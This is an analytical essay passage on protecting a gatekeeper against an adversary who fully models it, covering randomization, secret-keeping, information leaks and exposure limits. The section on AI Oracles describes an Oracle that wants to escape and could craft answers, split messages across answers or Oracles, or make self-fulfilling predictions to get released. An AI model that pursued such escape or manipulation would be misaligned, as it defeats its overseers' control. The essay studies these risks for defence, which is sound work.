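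The voting argument needs a decision with only two possible answers. Suppose instead that a classifier has to label photographs of a cat, a dog and a fox, and that for each pair of animals, an adversary can turn either photograph into the same ambiguous image. A deterministic classifier has to give each of the three ambiguous images a single label, which is wrong for at least one animal in the pair. At least two of the three animals are therefore open to attack, so its error rate is at least two thirds. A classifier that tosses a fair coin between the two possible animals is wrong only half the time.

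*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study problems with more than two classes, which most earlier theory had left out. It concludes that randomization can be crucial in these problems.

### Tossing the coins in advance

When each message has a single right answer, a defender can often replace a randomized policy with a deterministic one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves a general theorem of this kind. The defender draws many sets of random bits in advance, runs the randomized policy on each message once with each set, and takes the majority answer. This works nearly as well as the original policy, provided the original was wrong noticeably less than half the time on the worst message the adversary could send.

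Suppose a randomized gatekeeper has at most a 10% chance of error on each 1,000-bit message. If it takes a majority vote over *t* independent sets of coin flips, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that at least half are wrong about a given message to e^(−0.32*t*). Across all 2^1000 possible messages, the chance that the vote is wrong about any of them is at most 2^1000 × e^(−0.32*t*), which is below 1% when *t* is about 2,200. Fixing those coin flips in advance would therefore almost certainly give the gatekeeper a deterministic policy that no message defeats, even if the adversary could see all the flips.

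So if a randomized policy is right more than half the time by a clear margin on every message, it doesn't need randomness to be safe. Randomness mainly saves work, since the voting policy does 2,200 times as much. The gatekeeper with ten control questions could likewise catch every liar by asking all ten, if it had the time.

In matching pennies and the three-animal example, the best randomized policy is right only half the time, so a majority vote would not reliably give the right answer. A verifier also cannot fix its coin flips before a long interactive proof, because the prover would then know the later questions when giving its earlier answers.

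Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with networks that use random filters. A vote of 11 networks with fixed filters was right 63.0% of the time under a standard attack, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 draws of fresh filters. The two also differed by less than 1.5 percentage points on three other measures. They trained each network for its own fixed filters, so this isn't a pure test of the theorem. Both systems also scored higher against AutoAttack, normally one of the strongest attacks, than against the simpler standard attack, which is odd and may mean that the attacks were not well suited to these defences.

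Random noise can also provide a guarantee. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each number in the input before classifying it. If the adversary can move the input by a distance of at most α, it can raise the error rate by no more than

2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1.

With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, this is about 20 percentage points, whatever the adversary knows or can compute. The noise works because it makes two nearby inputs look almost the same to the classifier, but it also hides some of the information the classifier needs. The guarantee does not help against a persuader who can send an entirely different message.

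### When one message defeats every policy

A mixture protects the defender only to the extent that its policies fail on different inputs. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for this. The mixture's error rate under attack equals the largest share of the mixture that the adversary can fool with a single change to an input, averaged over all the original inputs. If one change fools every policy in the mixture, the share for that input is 100% and randomizing makes no difference.

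The amount that mixing saves is called the matching penny gap. It is the share of policies the adversary could fool with a separate attack on each, minus the largest share it can fool with a single attack. If a liar has a message that works on each of ten rulebooks, but no message that works on more than three, the gap is 70 percentage points. If a single message works on all ten, the gap is zero, even though the gatekeeper's choice of rulebook is just as unpredictable.

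An adversary with a full model will look for messages that exploit these overlaps. Suppose each of ten rulebooks opens the gate for one bad message in 100, and their mistakes are independent. The adversary tries random messages on all ten rulebooks and sends the one that gets past the most rulebooks. The table gives the typical result.

| Messages tried | Rulebooks the best one convinces | Chance that the gate opens |
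|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 2 | 20% |
| One million | 4 | 40% |
| One billion | 5 | 50% |
| One trillion | 7 | 70% |

Finding a message that convinces all ten would take about 10^20 trials. Randomizing therefore protects the defender here, though less so against a long search. If the ten rulebooks all make the same mistakes, however, 300 trials give the adversary a 95% chance of finding a message that always works.

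Real policies are probably somewhere between these extremes. The adversary that beat KataGo seldom beat Leela Zero, so a defender who chose at random between the two programs would have roughly halved the adversary's win rate. But the human expert who learned the ring attack beat both programs, so the same mixture would have protected much less against him.

A defender can't easily avoid this by collecting more rulebooks. Accurate rulebooks must agree on most ordinary messages, and Fawzi and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, classifiers that rarely disagree share most of their weak points. A person who picks a mood at random before reading a message has the same problem, because their beliefs and blind spots are probably the same in every mood.

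## Keeping the randomness unknown to the adversary

Randomizing protects a gatekeeper only while the adversary can't predict the next draw. An adversary who could predict every draw would always know which rulebook it faced. On average it would do at least as well as it does against the gatekeeper's best single rulebook, so the gatekeeper would gain nothing by randomizing. Most adversaries know less, and the protection that remains depends on which draws they learn about and when.

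### When the adversary sees each answer

Paging is a standard problem for online algorithms. A computer has a fast memory with room for *K* pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't there, the computer fetches it, which counts as a fault, and removes another page to make room. It must choose which page to remove without knowing the later requests. The competitive ratio compares its number of faults with the fewest possible if all the requests had been known in advance.

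Suppose there are *K* + 1 pages and the fast memory holds *K*, so one page is always missing. An adversary with a full model of a deterministic algorithm knows which page is missing and requests it every time, so every request causes a fault. Someone who knew the whole sequence in advance could always remove the page whose next request is furthest away, and would have at most one fault in every *K* requests. The ratio of the algorithm's faults to theirs is therefore at least *K*.

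A randomized algorithm does much better against an oblivious adversary, who must fix all the requests in advance. Ben-David and colleagues report that the best possible ratio is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*. With room for 100 pages, this is about 5.2, compared with 100 for the best deterministic algorithm. But the advantage disappears if the adversary can see which page the algorithm has just removed, because the adversary can then request that page next.

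Ben-David and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of problems. If a randomized algorithm achieves some ratio against their adaptive offline adversary, who sees all the algorithm's past answers and answers the same requests itself with hindsight, then some deterministic algorithm achieves the same ratio. The proof treats the problem as a game between a player who makes requests and a player who answers them. If the requester could force a higher ratio against every deterministic algorithm, it could also force one against any random mixture of them. The randomized algorithm is such a mixture and achieves its ratio, so the requester can't force a higher one against every deterministic algorithm. Since the players take turns and hide nothing, some deterministic algorithm must then stay within the ratio.

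This adversary only has to see each answer in time to make it a bad one, so it doesn't need to foresee the coin tosses. The randomized predictor in the 1,000-round guessing game would also be wrong every time if the adversary could choose each bit after seeing the guess. The coins help the predictor only because the adversary has to choose each bit before the predictor tosses them.

The theorem guarantees that a deterministic algorithm exists, but a computer may be unable to run it. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a randomized program achieves a ratio of 1, while no deterministic program achieves any fixed ratio. The theorem also applies only when the answerer knows the whole position. *The Scheduler is Very Powerful in Competitive Analysis of Distributed List Accessing* (2018) describes a problem in which several processors each see only part of the system. The best deterministic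 ratio there is 3/2, but a randomized algorithm achieves 23/16 even against the adaptive offline adversary. Several gatekeepers who can't see one another's gates might gain from randomizing for the same reason.

### Programs with nothing to hide

In the white-box game of Ajtai and colleagues, the adversary sees everything about a streaming program except the random bits the program hasn't drawn yet, and wins if the program ever gives a wrong answer.

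Approximate counting remains possible in this game. An exact count up to a billion takes 30 bits of memory. The Morris counter stores only a small number *c*, and raises it by one with probability 1/2^*c* whenever an item arrives. Its estimate of the count is 2^*c* − 1. Raising *c* by one adds 2^*c* to the estimate, so each item adds exactly 1 on average, whatever *c* is at the time. After a billion items *c* is about 30, which takes five or six bits to store. This simple version is often wrong by a factor of two or so, but smaller steps make it more accurate and use little extra memory.

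The adversary only decides whether another item arrives, and seeing *c* doesn't help because the item's effect on the count depends on a coin that the program hasn't tossed yet. Ajtai and colleagues prove that the counter stays accurate with high probability, and that any deterministic program needs far more memory to keep a long count, even if it has a clock that shows how many steps have passed. So randomness can help a defender who has no secrets.

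Counting the different items in the data is much harder. Suppose Alice feeds the program 500,000 items from a list of a million, then passes its memory to Bob, who feeds in 500,000 items of his own. Their sets are either identical or different enough that together they contain at least 550,000 different items. Bob can tell which from a sufficiently accurate estimate. If the program survives the white-box game, it must work even when an adversary picks Bob's items after seeing Alice's coin flips. Some sequence of Alice's flips must therefore work for every set Bob could have, and she can fix that sequence in advance. Bob can try every possible sequence of flips for his part and take the majority answer. This makes their method deterministic, and mathematicians have proved that any deterministic method for this problem requires Alice to send a number of bits proportional to the length of the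 list, so the program's memory must be at least that large.

If her coins were hidden, Alice could instead send a short random fingerprint of her set. The fingerprint relies on coins she tossed before Bob's items arrived, so an adversary who sees the coins can choose a different set with the same fingerprint. The Morris counter never relies on earlier coin tosses in this way.

The proof assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power. Against an adversary with realistic computing power, Ajtai and colleagues summarize the data with a table of random numbers that everyone can see. They divide the list of possible items into blocks and keep a short summary of each block. Some blocks that contain items would have a summary of zero, but cryptographers believe that the problem of finding one is infeasible. The program can therefore treat blocks with a zero summary as empty and count the rest.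 The count is crude, since with a million possible items in 1,000 blocks of 1,000, it may be too low by a factor of up to 1,000. Feng and Woodruff (2023), in *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams*, use a similar assumption to recover the data exactly if only a few items are present, and otherwise to report that there are too many.

In their 2026 account of the field, Woodruff and Zhou also consider a program that can hide *k* bits from the adversary. Alice can't fix these bits in advance, but she can run a copy of the program for each of their 2^*k* possible values and send Bob the memory of every copy. For a list of *n* items, each memory must then hold about *n*/2^*k* bits, up to a constant factor. For a list of a million, 10 hidden bits lower the requirement to about a thousand bits of memory, and 20 reduce it to almost nothing. The argument therefore can't rule out that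 20 hidden bits are enough, though it doesn't prove that they are.

A program can need much less memory to estimate the squared length of a vector if it hides the contents of that memory from the adversary. In late 2025, *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (2025) described this task, for data with both additions and deletions, as a central open problem. Against an adversary who sees only the program's answers, the best method then known used memory that grew as roughly the 0.4 power of the length of the data. By July 2026, Woodruff and Zhou had presented a method whose memory grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of entries in the vector. In the white-box game, where the adversary also sees the program's memory, the same task needs memory proportional to the number of entries.

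### What a leak costs

Often the adversary learns something about the defender's secret but not all of it. Suppose that any fixed attack succeeds with probability at most *q* over the possible secrets, and that the adversary learns *k* bits about the secret before choosing its attack. Its chance of success is then at most

2^*k* × *q*.

The *k* leaked bits have 2^*k* possible values, and the adversary has one attack planned for each. It can succeed only if at least one of these attacks works on the actual secret. Each works with probability at most *q*, so the adversary succeeds with probability at most 2^*k* *q*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves this result for a problem in statistics, where an analyst who repeatedly uses the same data may find patterns that exist only in that data. Here the data are the secret, and the results of earlier analyses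 leak information about them.

If *q* is one in a million, the bound rises quickly.

| Bits leaked | Greatest chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3.3% |
| 20 | no limit |

The bound is nearly exact for a gatekeeper who has randomly chosen one of a million passwords. Ten bits of information about the password can narrow the possibilities to about a thousand, and 20 bits are enough to identify it.

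It makes no difference whether the adversary learns the bits from a stolen note, a pause before answering or the answers themselves. An adversary who watches the gatekeeper respond to ten messages learns at most ten bits, even if it chooses each message based on the earlier responses. It usually learns less. If the gate opens at most once in 1,000 responses, only 1,001 sequences of responses are possible, so the adversary learns at most about ten bits. Many streaming algorithms that resist an adversary who sees only their answers change those answers as rarely as they can, so that the answers reveal little about the coins.

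A longer secret helps only if it lowers *q*. If a gatekeeper uses a 1,000-bit key to choose between two rulebooks, and the adversary has a separate message that defeats each one, one of those messages works at least half the time even if none of the key leaks.

Cryptographers measure a secret by its min-entropy, which is *h* bits if the best guess is right with probability 1/2^*h*. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, proves that a leak of *k* bits lowers the min-entropy by at most *k* bits, on a suitable average. If 100 bits leak from a random 128-bit key, the adversary's best guess is right with an average probability of at most 1 in 268 million.

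Averaging the number of bits that remain unknown after a leak can overstate how safe a secret is. The paper gives an example in which a leak reveals a whole 1,000-bit secret half the time and nothing otherwise. The secret then has 500 bits left on average, but the adversary guesses it slightly more than half the time. The paper therefore averages the adversary's chance of success before converting it to bits, which gives slightly less than one bit.

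### Averaging over the noise

An adversary doesn't need to know the gatekeeper's coin flips if it can find a message that works for most of them. It can test a message on a simulated gatekeeper many times, with new coin flips each time, and measure how often the gate opens. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so the adversary can make small changes to the message and keep those that raise its success rate.

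Unknown randomness slows the adversary's search. With a deterministic gatekeeper, the adversary needs to run each message only once. With a randomized one, telling a message that works 31% of the time from one that works 30% of the time takes about 17,000 runs of each. But the adversary can do these runs in private, and they use only computing time.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested three defences that randomly alter an image before a network classifies it. The researchers' own defence, which adds noise to every pixel and then reduces the image's detail, made the classifier harder to fool for attackers who knew the network but not the defence. Attackers who knew everything about the defences defeated all three with methods that included averaging over the random changes. Stronger noise forced these attackers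 to compute for longer or make larger changes to the image. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this might still be enough protection if an attacker must work in real time or can make only very small changes.

An adversary can also try the real gatekeeper repeatedly. If a message works 1% of the time and the gatekeeper tosses new coins for every attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of opening the gate at least once. The gatekeeper can prevent this by storing the results of its first tosses and reusing them whenever the same sender returns. It must then keep the stored results secret, like the card it draws in the morning.

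### Where the unpredictability comes from

A physical draw made after the message arrives is the safest source of randomness against a full model, because the adversary has no result to copy when it makes its simulation. The draw doesn't have to be perfectly fair. In 2023, a group led by František Bartoš reported on 350,757 coin tosses, in which the coin landed with its starting side up 50.8% of the time. An adversary who saw the starting side would predict the result less than one percentage point better than chance, and would gain far more by tampering with the coin.

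Computers often stretch a short secret key into a long series of bits that look random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can distinguish these bits from coin tosses in a reasonable time, so a 256-bit key can replace a billion coin tosses against an outsider. Feng and Woodruff point out that this guarantee fails in the white-box game, because an adversary who sees the gatekeeper's current state also sees the key and can compute the same bits.

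A person's state also changes from hour to hour. The adversary can update its simulation when it knows about the events that cause a change. Changes caused by things it doesn't know about, such as a bad night's sleep or a conversation it didn't hear, act like random events with unknown odds, but the adversary can still look for a message that works whatever state the person is in.

People who try to act randomly switch too often, and the bias is large enough to exploit. People asked to make up a series of coin tosses typically switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time instead of 50%. If a guard does the same when choosing which of two doors to watch each night, a burglar who saw which door he watched last night can go to that door tonight and find it unguarded about 60% of the time.

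In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs built machines that exploited such habits in matching pennies. David Hagelbarger's machine won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against people, far too many to be luck. Claude Shannon built a simpler one that distinguished only eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had switched between them. If the player had reacted the same way the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted that reaction again; otherwise it chose at random. A modern adversary with a fitted model of the player could presumably do better.

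Practice may help people act randomly. The psychologist Allen Neuringer reported in 1986 that people who received feedback on their sequences learned to pass several statistical tests of randomness. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players at Wimbledon switched the direction of their serves too often to be random, while Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found no such pattern in professional football players' penalty kicks. But someone who passes a few general tests may still have a predictable habit of their own, which a full model of them would include.

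### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

In 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program developed by Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California, to schedule vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals. The program assumes that attackers may watch the airport for weeks and learn how often the police appear at each place. Based on how much harm an attack at each place would do, it calculates the odds of sending police there that best protect the airport against an attacker who knows those odds. It then draws a schedule at random using them.

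In this model, the police lose nothing if attackers learn the odds, but a copy of today's schedule would show attackers where nobody is on duty. Anyone who prepares the schedule or receives it early could leak it, so drawing it later leaves less time for a leak. Attacks on airports are too rare to show how much the program has improved security.

The police could overrule the program, for example by requiring a checkpoint at a certain time. This is useful when officers have information that the program lacks, but a predictable habit of overruling it can remove the protection. Suppose the guard draws the front door three nights in a row, and on the fourth night he guards the back door because he thinks it must be due. A burglar who knows this habit can wait until the guard has spent three nights in a row at the front, then go in through the front door on the fourth and take goods worth 3.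 If the guard always followed the draw, the burglar's expected gain would never exceed 0.75.

A persuader can exploit the same weakness in a gatekeeper who draws a control question at random. It can use its simulation to look for a message that makes the gatekeeper skip the question, perhaps because asking it seems cruel or a waste of time in an emergency. If the gatekeeper skips the question no matter which one is drawn, the message works every time. A lock that stays shut until the messenger answers the chosen question correctly would prevent this, but it would also keep out a messenger with a real emergency who doesn't know the answer.

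## Limiting what the adversary can send

A defender can also protect itself by limiting its exposure, the amount of adversary-chosen input that reaches it. The limit may apply to bits, messages or rounds of conversation, and it doesn't have to be secret. An adversary that knows the defender's program, its state and even its future coin tosses still can't send a long argument to a defender that accepts only one word.

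### Counting the possible messages

A *b*-bit channel can carry 2^*b* different messages. Suppose one in a million possible messages is a defeating message, and these are scattered at random. The table shows how many defeating messages each channel can carry on average.

| Bits | Possible messages | Defeating messages on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1,000 |

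An adversary with a full model and enough time will find any defeating message that the channel can carry, so the gatekeeper is safe only if no such message exists. The chance that at least one exists is about 0.1% if the channel carries 10 bits and practically 100% if it carries 30. The formula, 2^*b* times the frequency of defeating messages, has the same form as the bound on leaked secrets, but here *b* is the number of bits that enter the defender rather than the number that leave it.

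Making the gatekeeper more reliable helps little. If one message in a billion defeats it instead of one in a million, the channel can be only 10 bits wider for the same risk. A 30-bit channel can carry about a billion different messages, so on average one of them would defeat even the more reliable gatekeeper. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, so 30 bits is roughly a six-word sentence. On this estimate, a channel wide enough for an argument will almost always be wide enough for a message that defeats the gatekeeper.

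Real defeating messages are not scattered at random, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It is far too low when people have given short messages powerful meanings. Suppose a lit lamp beside the gate means "emergency, open at once". The channel carries only one bit, but an adversary who controls the lamp can defeat the gatekeeper by lighting it. The estimate for this channel would be 0.000002 defeating messages, when there is actually one.

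The estimate can also be too pessimistic, because defeating messages probably resemble one another. Suppose that one 30-bit channel in a thousand holds a million of them and the rest hold none. The average is still 1,000 per channel, but a gatekeeper who picks a channel at random has a 99.9% chance of picking a safe one.

A defender can do better than picking at random if the list of messages is short enough to read. At one minute per message, someone could check all 1,024 messages of a 10-bit channel in about 17 hours, while checking a billion would take about 2,000 years. A deterministic gatekeeper in a known state can respond to a 10-bit message in at most 1,024 ways, however clever the sender is. Its designers can therefore find out beforehand whether any response would be disastrous.

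This protection disappears if the limit applies only to each message. A gatekeeper who accepts three 10-bit messages and remembers them has in effect accepted a 30-bit message, and the adversary can search all of the roughly one billion combinations. A program can avoid this by returning to exactly the same state after each message. If it is also deterministic and withstands each of the 1,024 possible 10-bit messages once, it will always withstand them. People can't erase their memories like this, so a limit for a person has to cover everything the adversary ever sends.

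### Surviving repeated attempts

If each exposure succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the defender survives *n* exposures with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Exposures | Survival if each succeeds 1% of the time | Survival if each succeeds 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | 0.7% |

Randomizing alone can't protect a defender for whom one failure is irreversible, because the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts. The guard with two doors can restock the goods he loses, worth 0.75 a night on average, but that average would matter little if the first burglary ended everything. The gatekeeper who asks one of ten control questions at random stops nine liars in ten, but after seven liars it has probably let one in, and after 44 the chance is over 99%. A better randomized policy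 only delays the failure unless it reduces the adversary's chance of success to zero, or close enough to zero as the attempts continue.

A cap on the number of exposures gives a firmer guarantee. If there are at most *n* exposures and the adversary succeeds at each with probability at most *q*, the chance that it succeeds at least once is at most *n* × *q*, whether or not the attempts are independent. Ten exposures at 1% each therefore carry a risk of at most 10%. The 1% limit must also hold for later attempts, when the adversary has seen which earlier ones failed.

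A cap on the number of messages works only if the gatekeeper's decisions are partly random or the adversary doesn't know everything about it. If a deterministic gatekeeper has a defeating input, an adversary with a full model sends that input first, so even a cap of one message fails. Only a limit on the message's content could stop the attack.

A defender that learned quickly enough would not need a cap on attempts. If the chance of success were 1% on the first attempt and halved with each later one, the chances would add up to less than 2%, however many attempts there were. Such fast learning seems unlikely given the experiments on Go programs, in which a new adversary could still often beat KataGo after its nine rounds of training.

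For persuasion, a cap should apply to rounds as well as conversations, since a conversation changes people's opinions more than a single message does. Limiting length and speed also helps, but in the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, these limits only brought the AI from more persuasive than coached debaters to about as persuasive.

### Making oneself unreachable

The strictest limit is to receive nothing. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining and threats, points out that a threat can't work unless it reaches its target. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't contact. Schelling even suggests a law confining all the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, though he admits it may be impractical.

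He finds an example of the opposite mistake in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. A woman goes to Angelo, who is ruling in the Duke's place, to plead for her condemned brother's life. Angelo proposes a dishonourable bargain, and when she refuses, he threatens to have her brother tortured. Angelo had no reason to torture the brother until he had someone to threaten, so the sister's visit made matters worse.

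Targets usually set this kind of limit themselves, but an employer can also do it, for example by rotating watchmen so that nobody knows whom to threaten. The limit can fail if the target closes the channel too late, since being out of town doesn't help once the adversary has irrevocably committed itself to the threat. It can also fail if the adversary doesn't know the channel is closed. The adversary then makes the threat, gets no response, and may have to carry it out, which harms both sides. Schelling therefore wants soldiers facing a riot to show the crowd that no message is getting through, by catching no one's eye and not blushing at the jeers.

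An argument that nobody reads does no damage, so a gatekeeper worried only about persuasion doesn't need to announce that it is ignoring arguments.

Some of Schelling's other examples close a channel only partly. A firm that hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency can still send demands, but it no longer hears the debtors' pleas and threats. The secret ballot blocks information in the other direction. Because secrecy is compulsory, voters can't prove how they voted, so nobody gains much by bribing or threatening them. Voters can still listen to anyone they like, so they lose no honest arguments but aren't protected from dishonest ones.

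### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen safely. The political theorist Jon Elster used this story to study precommitment, which, as Verbeek explains Elster's definition, means acting now in a way that leaves oneself fewer alternatives later. Having more alternatives is usually better, and Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* is about the exceptions.

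In Ulysses's plan, Ulysses hears everything but can't act on it, while the rowers can act but hear nothing. A gatekeeper could copy this arrangement by having one person read all the messages and giving the key to another who reads none. The reader could learn a great deal from the adversary, but no message would open the gate, even if it gave a good reason to. Using what the reader has learned requires a channel from the reader to the person with the key, and an adversary who has persuaded the reader can use that channel too. Even if the reader can only ring a bell that means "open", that one bit is enough for the adversary to get the gate opened.

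Who sets the limit matters too. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, which opens his book on the subject, Elster (2000) says he changed his mind about constitutions after the historian Jens Arup Seip remarked that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he notes that Ulysses put the wax in other men's ears. A persuader may also want to control what a listener hears, and can use a limit on exposure to cut off everyone who would answer its arguments.

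Writers on precommitment have traditionally described it as a decision made in a cool moment to prevent one made later in the heat of the moment, a view Elster (2003) discusses in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*. In an example from Seneca's *On Anger*, Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters that various men had sent to his rival Pompey and burned them so that he would have no occasion to be angry with the writers. This works if the danger comes later, but an adversary with a full model of Caesar could approach him in the cool moment and persuade him to keep the letters. The defender therefore has to set the limit before the adversary can reach the defender.

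### A short list of answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply a limit on exposure to Oracles, which they define as AI systems that can only answer questions. They assume that an Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

In the low-bandwidth Oracle design, users draw up a list of allowed answers, and the Oracle can only choose from it. In the extreme case, it may answer only yes or no. If users need more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

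A short answer can still be useful. Suppose users ask the Oracle which of 11 companies' shares will do best over the next week. A week later, they rank the companies and reward the Oracle according to the rank of its choice, with 1 for the best, 0.9 for the second best and so on down to 0 for the worst. The Oracle's answer contains less than four bits, but it may reflect a great deal of analysis.

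Armstrong and O'Rorke describe how safe answers can combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the users trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each chooses from 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and the two Oracles could each supply half of a message that gets them both released. If the users can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second, the first Oracle has no reason to cooperate. A single Oracle that cares about its future rewards could also spread a dangerous message over several answers, so the design requires that it care only about the reward for its next answer.

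Another weakness is that an answer can make itself true. If the Oracle names a company, investors may buy the shares and push up the price. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an Oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may word it so that it becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. A fixed list removes that freedom, but an answer on the list can still make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear the Oracle's answer.

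The list of allowed answers also has to suit the question. They consider it highly unlikely that a yes or a no would get the Oracle released, which is reasonable for a question about share prices. But if the gatekeeper asks "Is it safe to let you out?" and acts on the reply, a "yes" is enough to get the Oracle released, so by their own rule it doesn't belong on the list for that question.

Their second design does not limit the answer's length and is meant to remove the Oracle's motive for manipulation. On rare, random occasions, a machine hides the answer from everyone and later scores it against what actually happened. The Oracle earns rewards only on those occasions, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when the forecasts were hidden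 but not when they were public, because public forecasts changed the profits. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

This avoids much of the downside of short answers, but it requires control over the adversary's rewards. A developer may have that control over an AI system it is training, but a gatekeeper does not have it over a stranger who already wants the gate open.

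### What the limit keeps out

Every limit also excludes some good reasons, and with a limit of zero the gatekeeper never opens. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives a way to measure this loss. In one example, each of five facts is equally likely to favour the speaker or not, and the listener should agree if at least three do. The speaker knows all the facts and the listener's rule. He can't lie, but he can show only a limited number of facts and will choose favourable ones.

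If the speaker may show two facts, a naive listener agrees whenever both are favourable. This rule is wrong when exactly two of the five facts favour the speaker, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible combinations. The listener can do better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and agreeing only if the speaker shows two favourable facts from the same group. When at least three facts are favourable, two of them must be in the same group, so a speaker with a good case always succeeds. A speaker with a bad case succeeds in only four of the 32 combinations.

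The table gives the lowest error rate for each limit. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate the rates for two and three facts, and the other two rows come from checking every possible rule.

| Facts the speaker may show | Best rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always refuse | 50% |
| One | Agree only if shown one particular fact | 31% |
| Two | Agree if shown two from the same group | 12.5% |
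| Three | Agree if shown any three | 0% |

Both objections to the limit are therefore correct here. A tighter limit loses good information, so the listener is wrong more often, and it lets the speaker mislead the listener by choosing which true facts to send. But a listener who expects this selection can choose a rule that accounts for it. With two facts, a listener using the better rule makes 60% fewer errors than a naive listener, even though the speaker knows the rule.

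Glazer and Rubinstein prove that in this model some deterministic rule is always at least as good as any randomized one, so randomizing can't improve on these figures. Randomizing can help when the listener, instead of the speaker, chooses what to reveal. Their earlier paper, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), studies a listener who hears a claim about two aspects of a case and can check only one. This listener often needs to choose the aspect at random, as does the gatekeeper with ten control questions.

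A listener also shouldn't assume that the speaker has shown its best fact. *Selected Facts* analyses a similar game in which the speaker sometimes holds back the strongest fact in its favour, so the speaker's case may be better than it looks.

These models assume that the listener can trust every fact it receives. When it can't, letting more messages through may let in more falsehoods, which weakens the argument for a loose limit. A sensible compromise is to admit what the gatekeeper can check and restrict everything else. The gatekeeper can also save bits by asking for what it needs to know instead of letting the sender choose the subject, and the answers to ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 situations.

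The right limit depends on how much harm a failure would do. If one more message has an average value of *v* and brings a chance *q* of a harm *h*, the gatekeeper should read it when *v* is greater than *q* × *h*. With a value of 1 and a harm of 50, the risk must be below 2% per message. With a harm of 10,000, it must be below 0.01%. The first few messages usually contain most of the useful information, so *v* falls as the conversation continues, and the cap should be set where *v* drops below *q* × *h*.

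### Third parties and the rule for lifting the limit

An adversary who can't reach the gatekeeper can try to persuade someone who can. Schelling's kidnapping law would have to confine every friend and relative of the victim, since the kidnapper needs to reach only one.

The gatekeeper can respond by counting everything it receives toward one limit, whoever sends it. If a colleague can communicate with it only by pressing one of two buttons, he passes on at most one bit per press, however thoroughly the adversary has persuaded him. But honest colleagues then use up the same small limit. Limiting what colleagues hear instead would also require limiting what their friends hear, what those friends' friends hear, and so on.

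An adversary can also reach the gatekeeper through the gatekeeper's own senses, for example by lighting a fire behind the gate. A strict limit is realistic for a program on an isolated computer, because engineers can list all its inputs. It is much less realistic for a person who has a family, reads the news and looks out of the window.

Most limits also need a rule for lifting them, and an adversary can attack that rule too. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026) opens by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer, Ulysses tells them beforehand to tie him tighter if he begs for release. If he had told them to untie him when he gave a good enough reason, the Sirens would only have needed a song that made him think of one. A rule for lifting a limit is a policy with its own error set, and an adversary with a full model of the defender can search for an input that defeats it.

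The best defense is a rule that depends on something the adversary can't influence. Ulysses's crew, for example, take the wax out of their ears once the ship has passed the Sirens, and no song can change the ship's position. Schelling mentions a similar case, the time lock on a bank vault. A robber gains nothing by threatening or persuading the manager at midnight, because the manager can't open the vault before morning. But the manager also can't open it for someone trapped inside, and a patient robber can come back when the lock releases.
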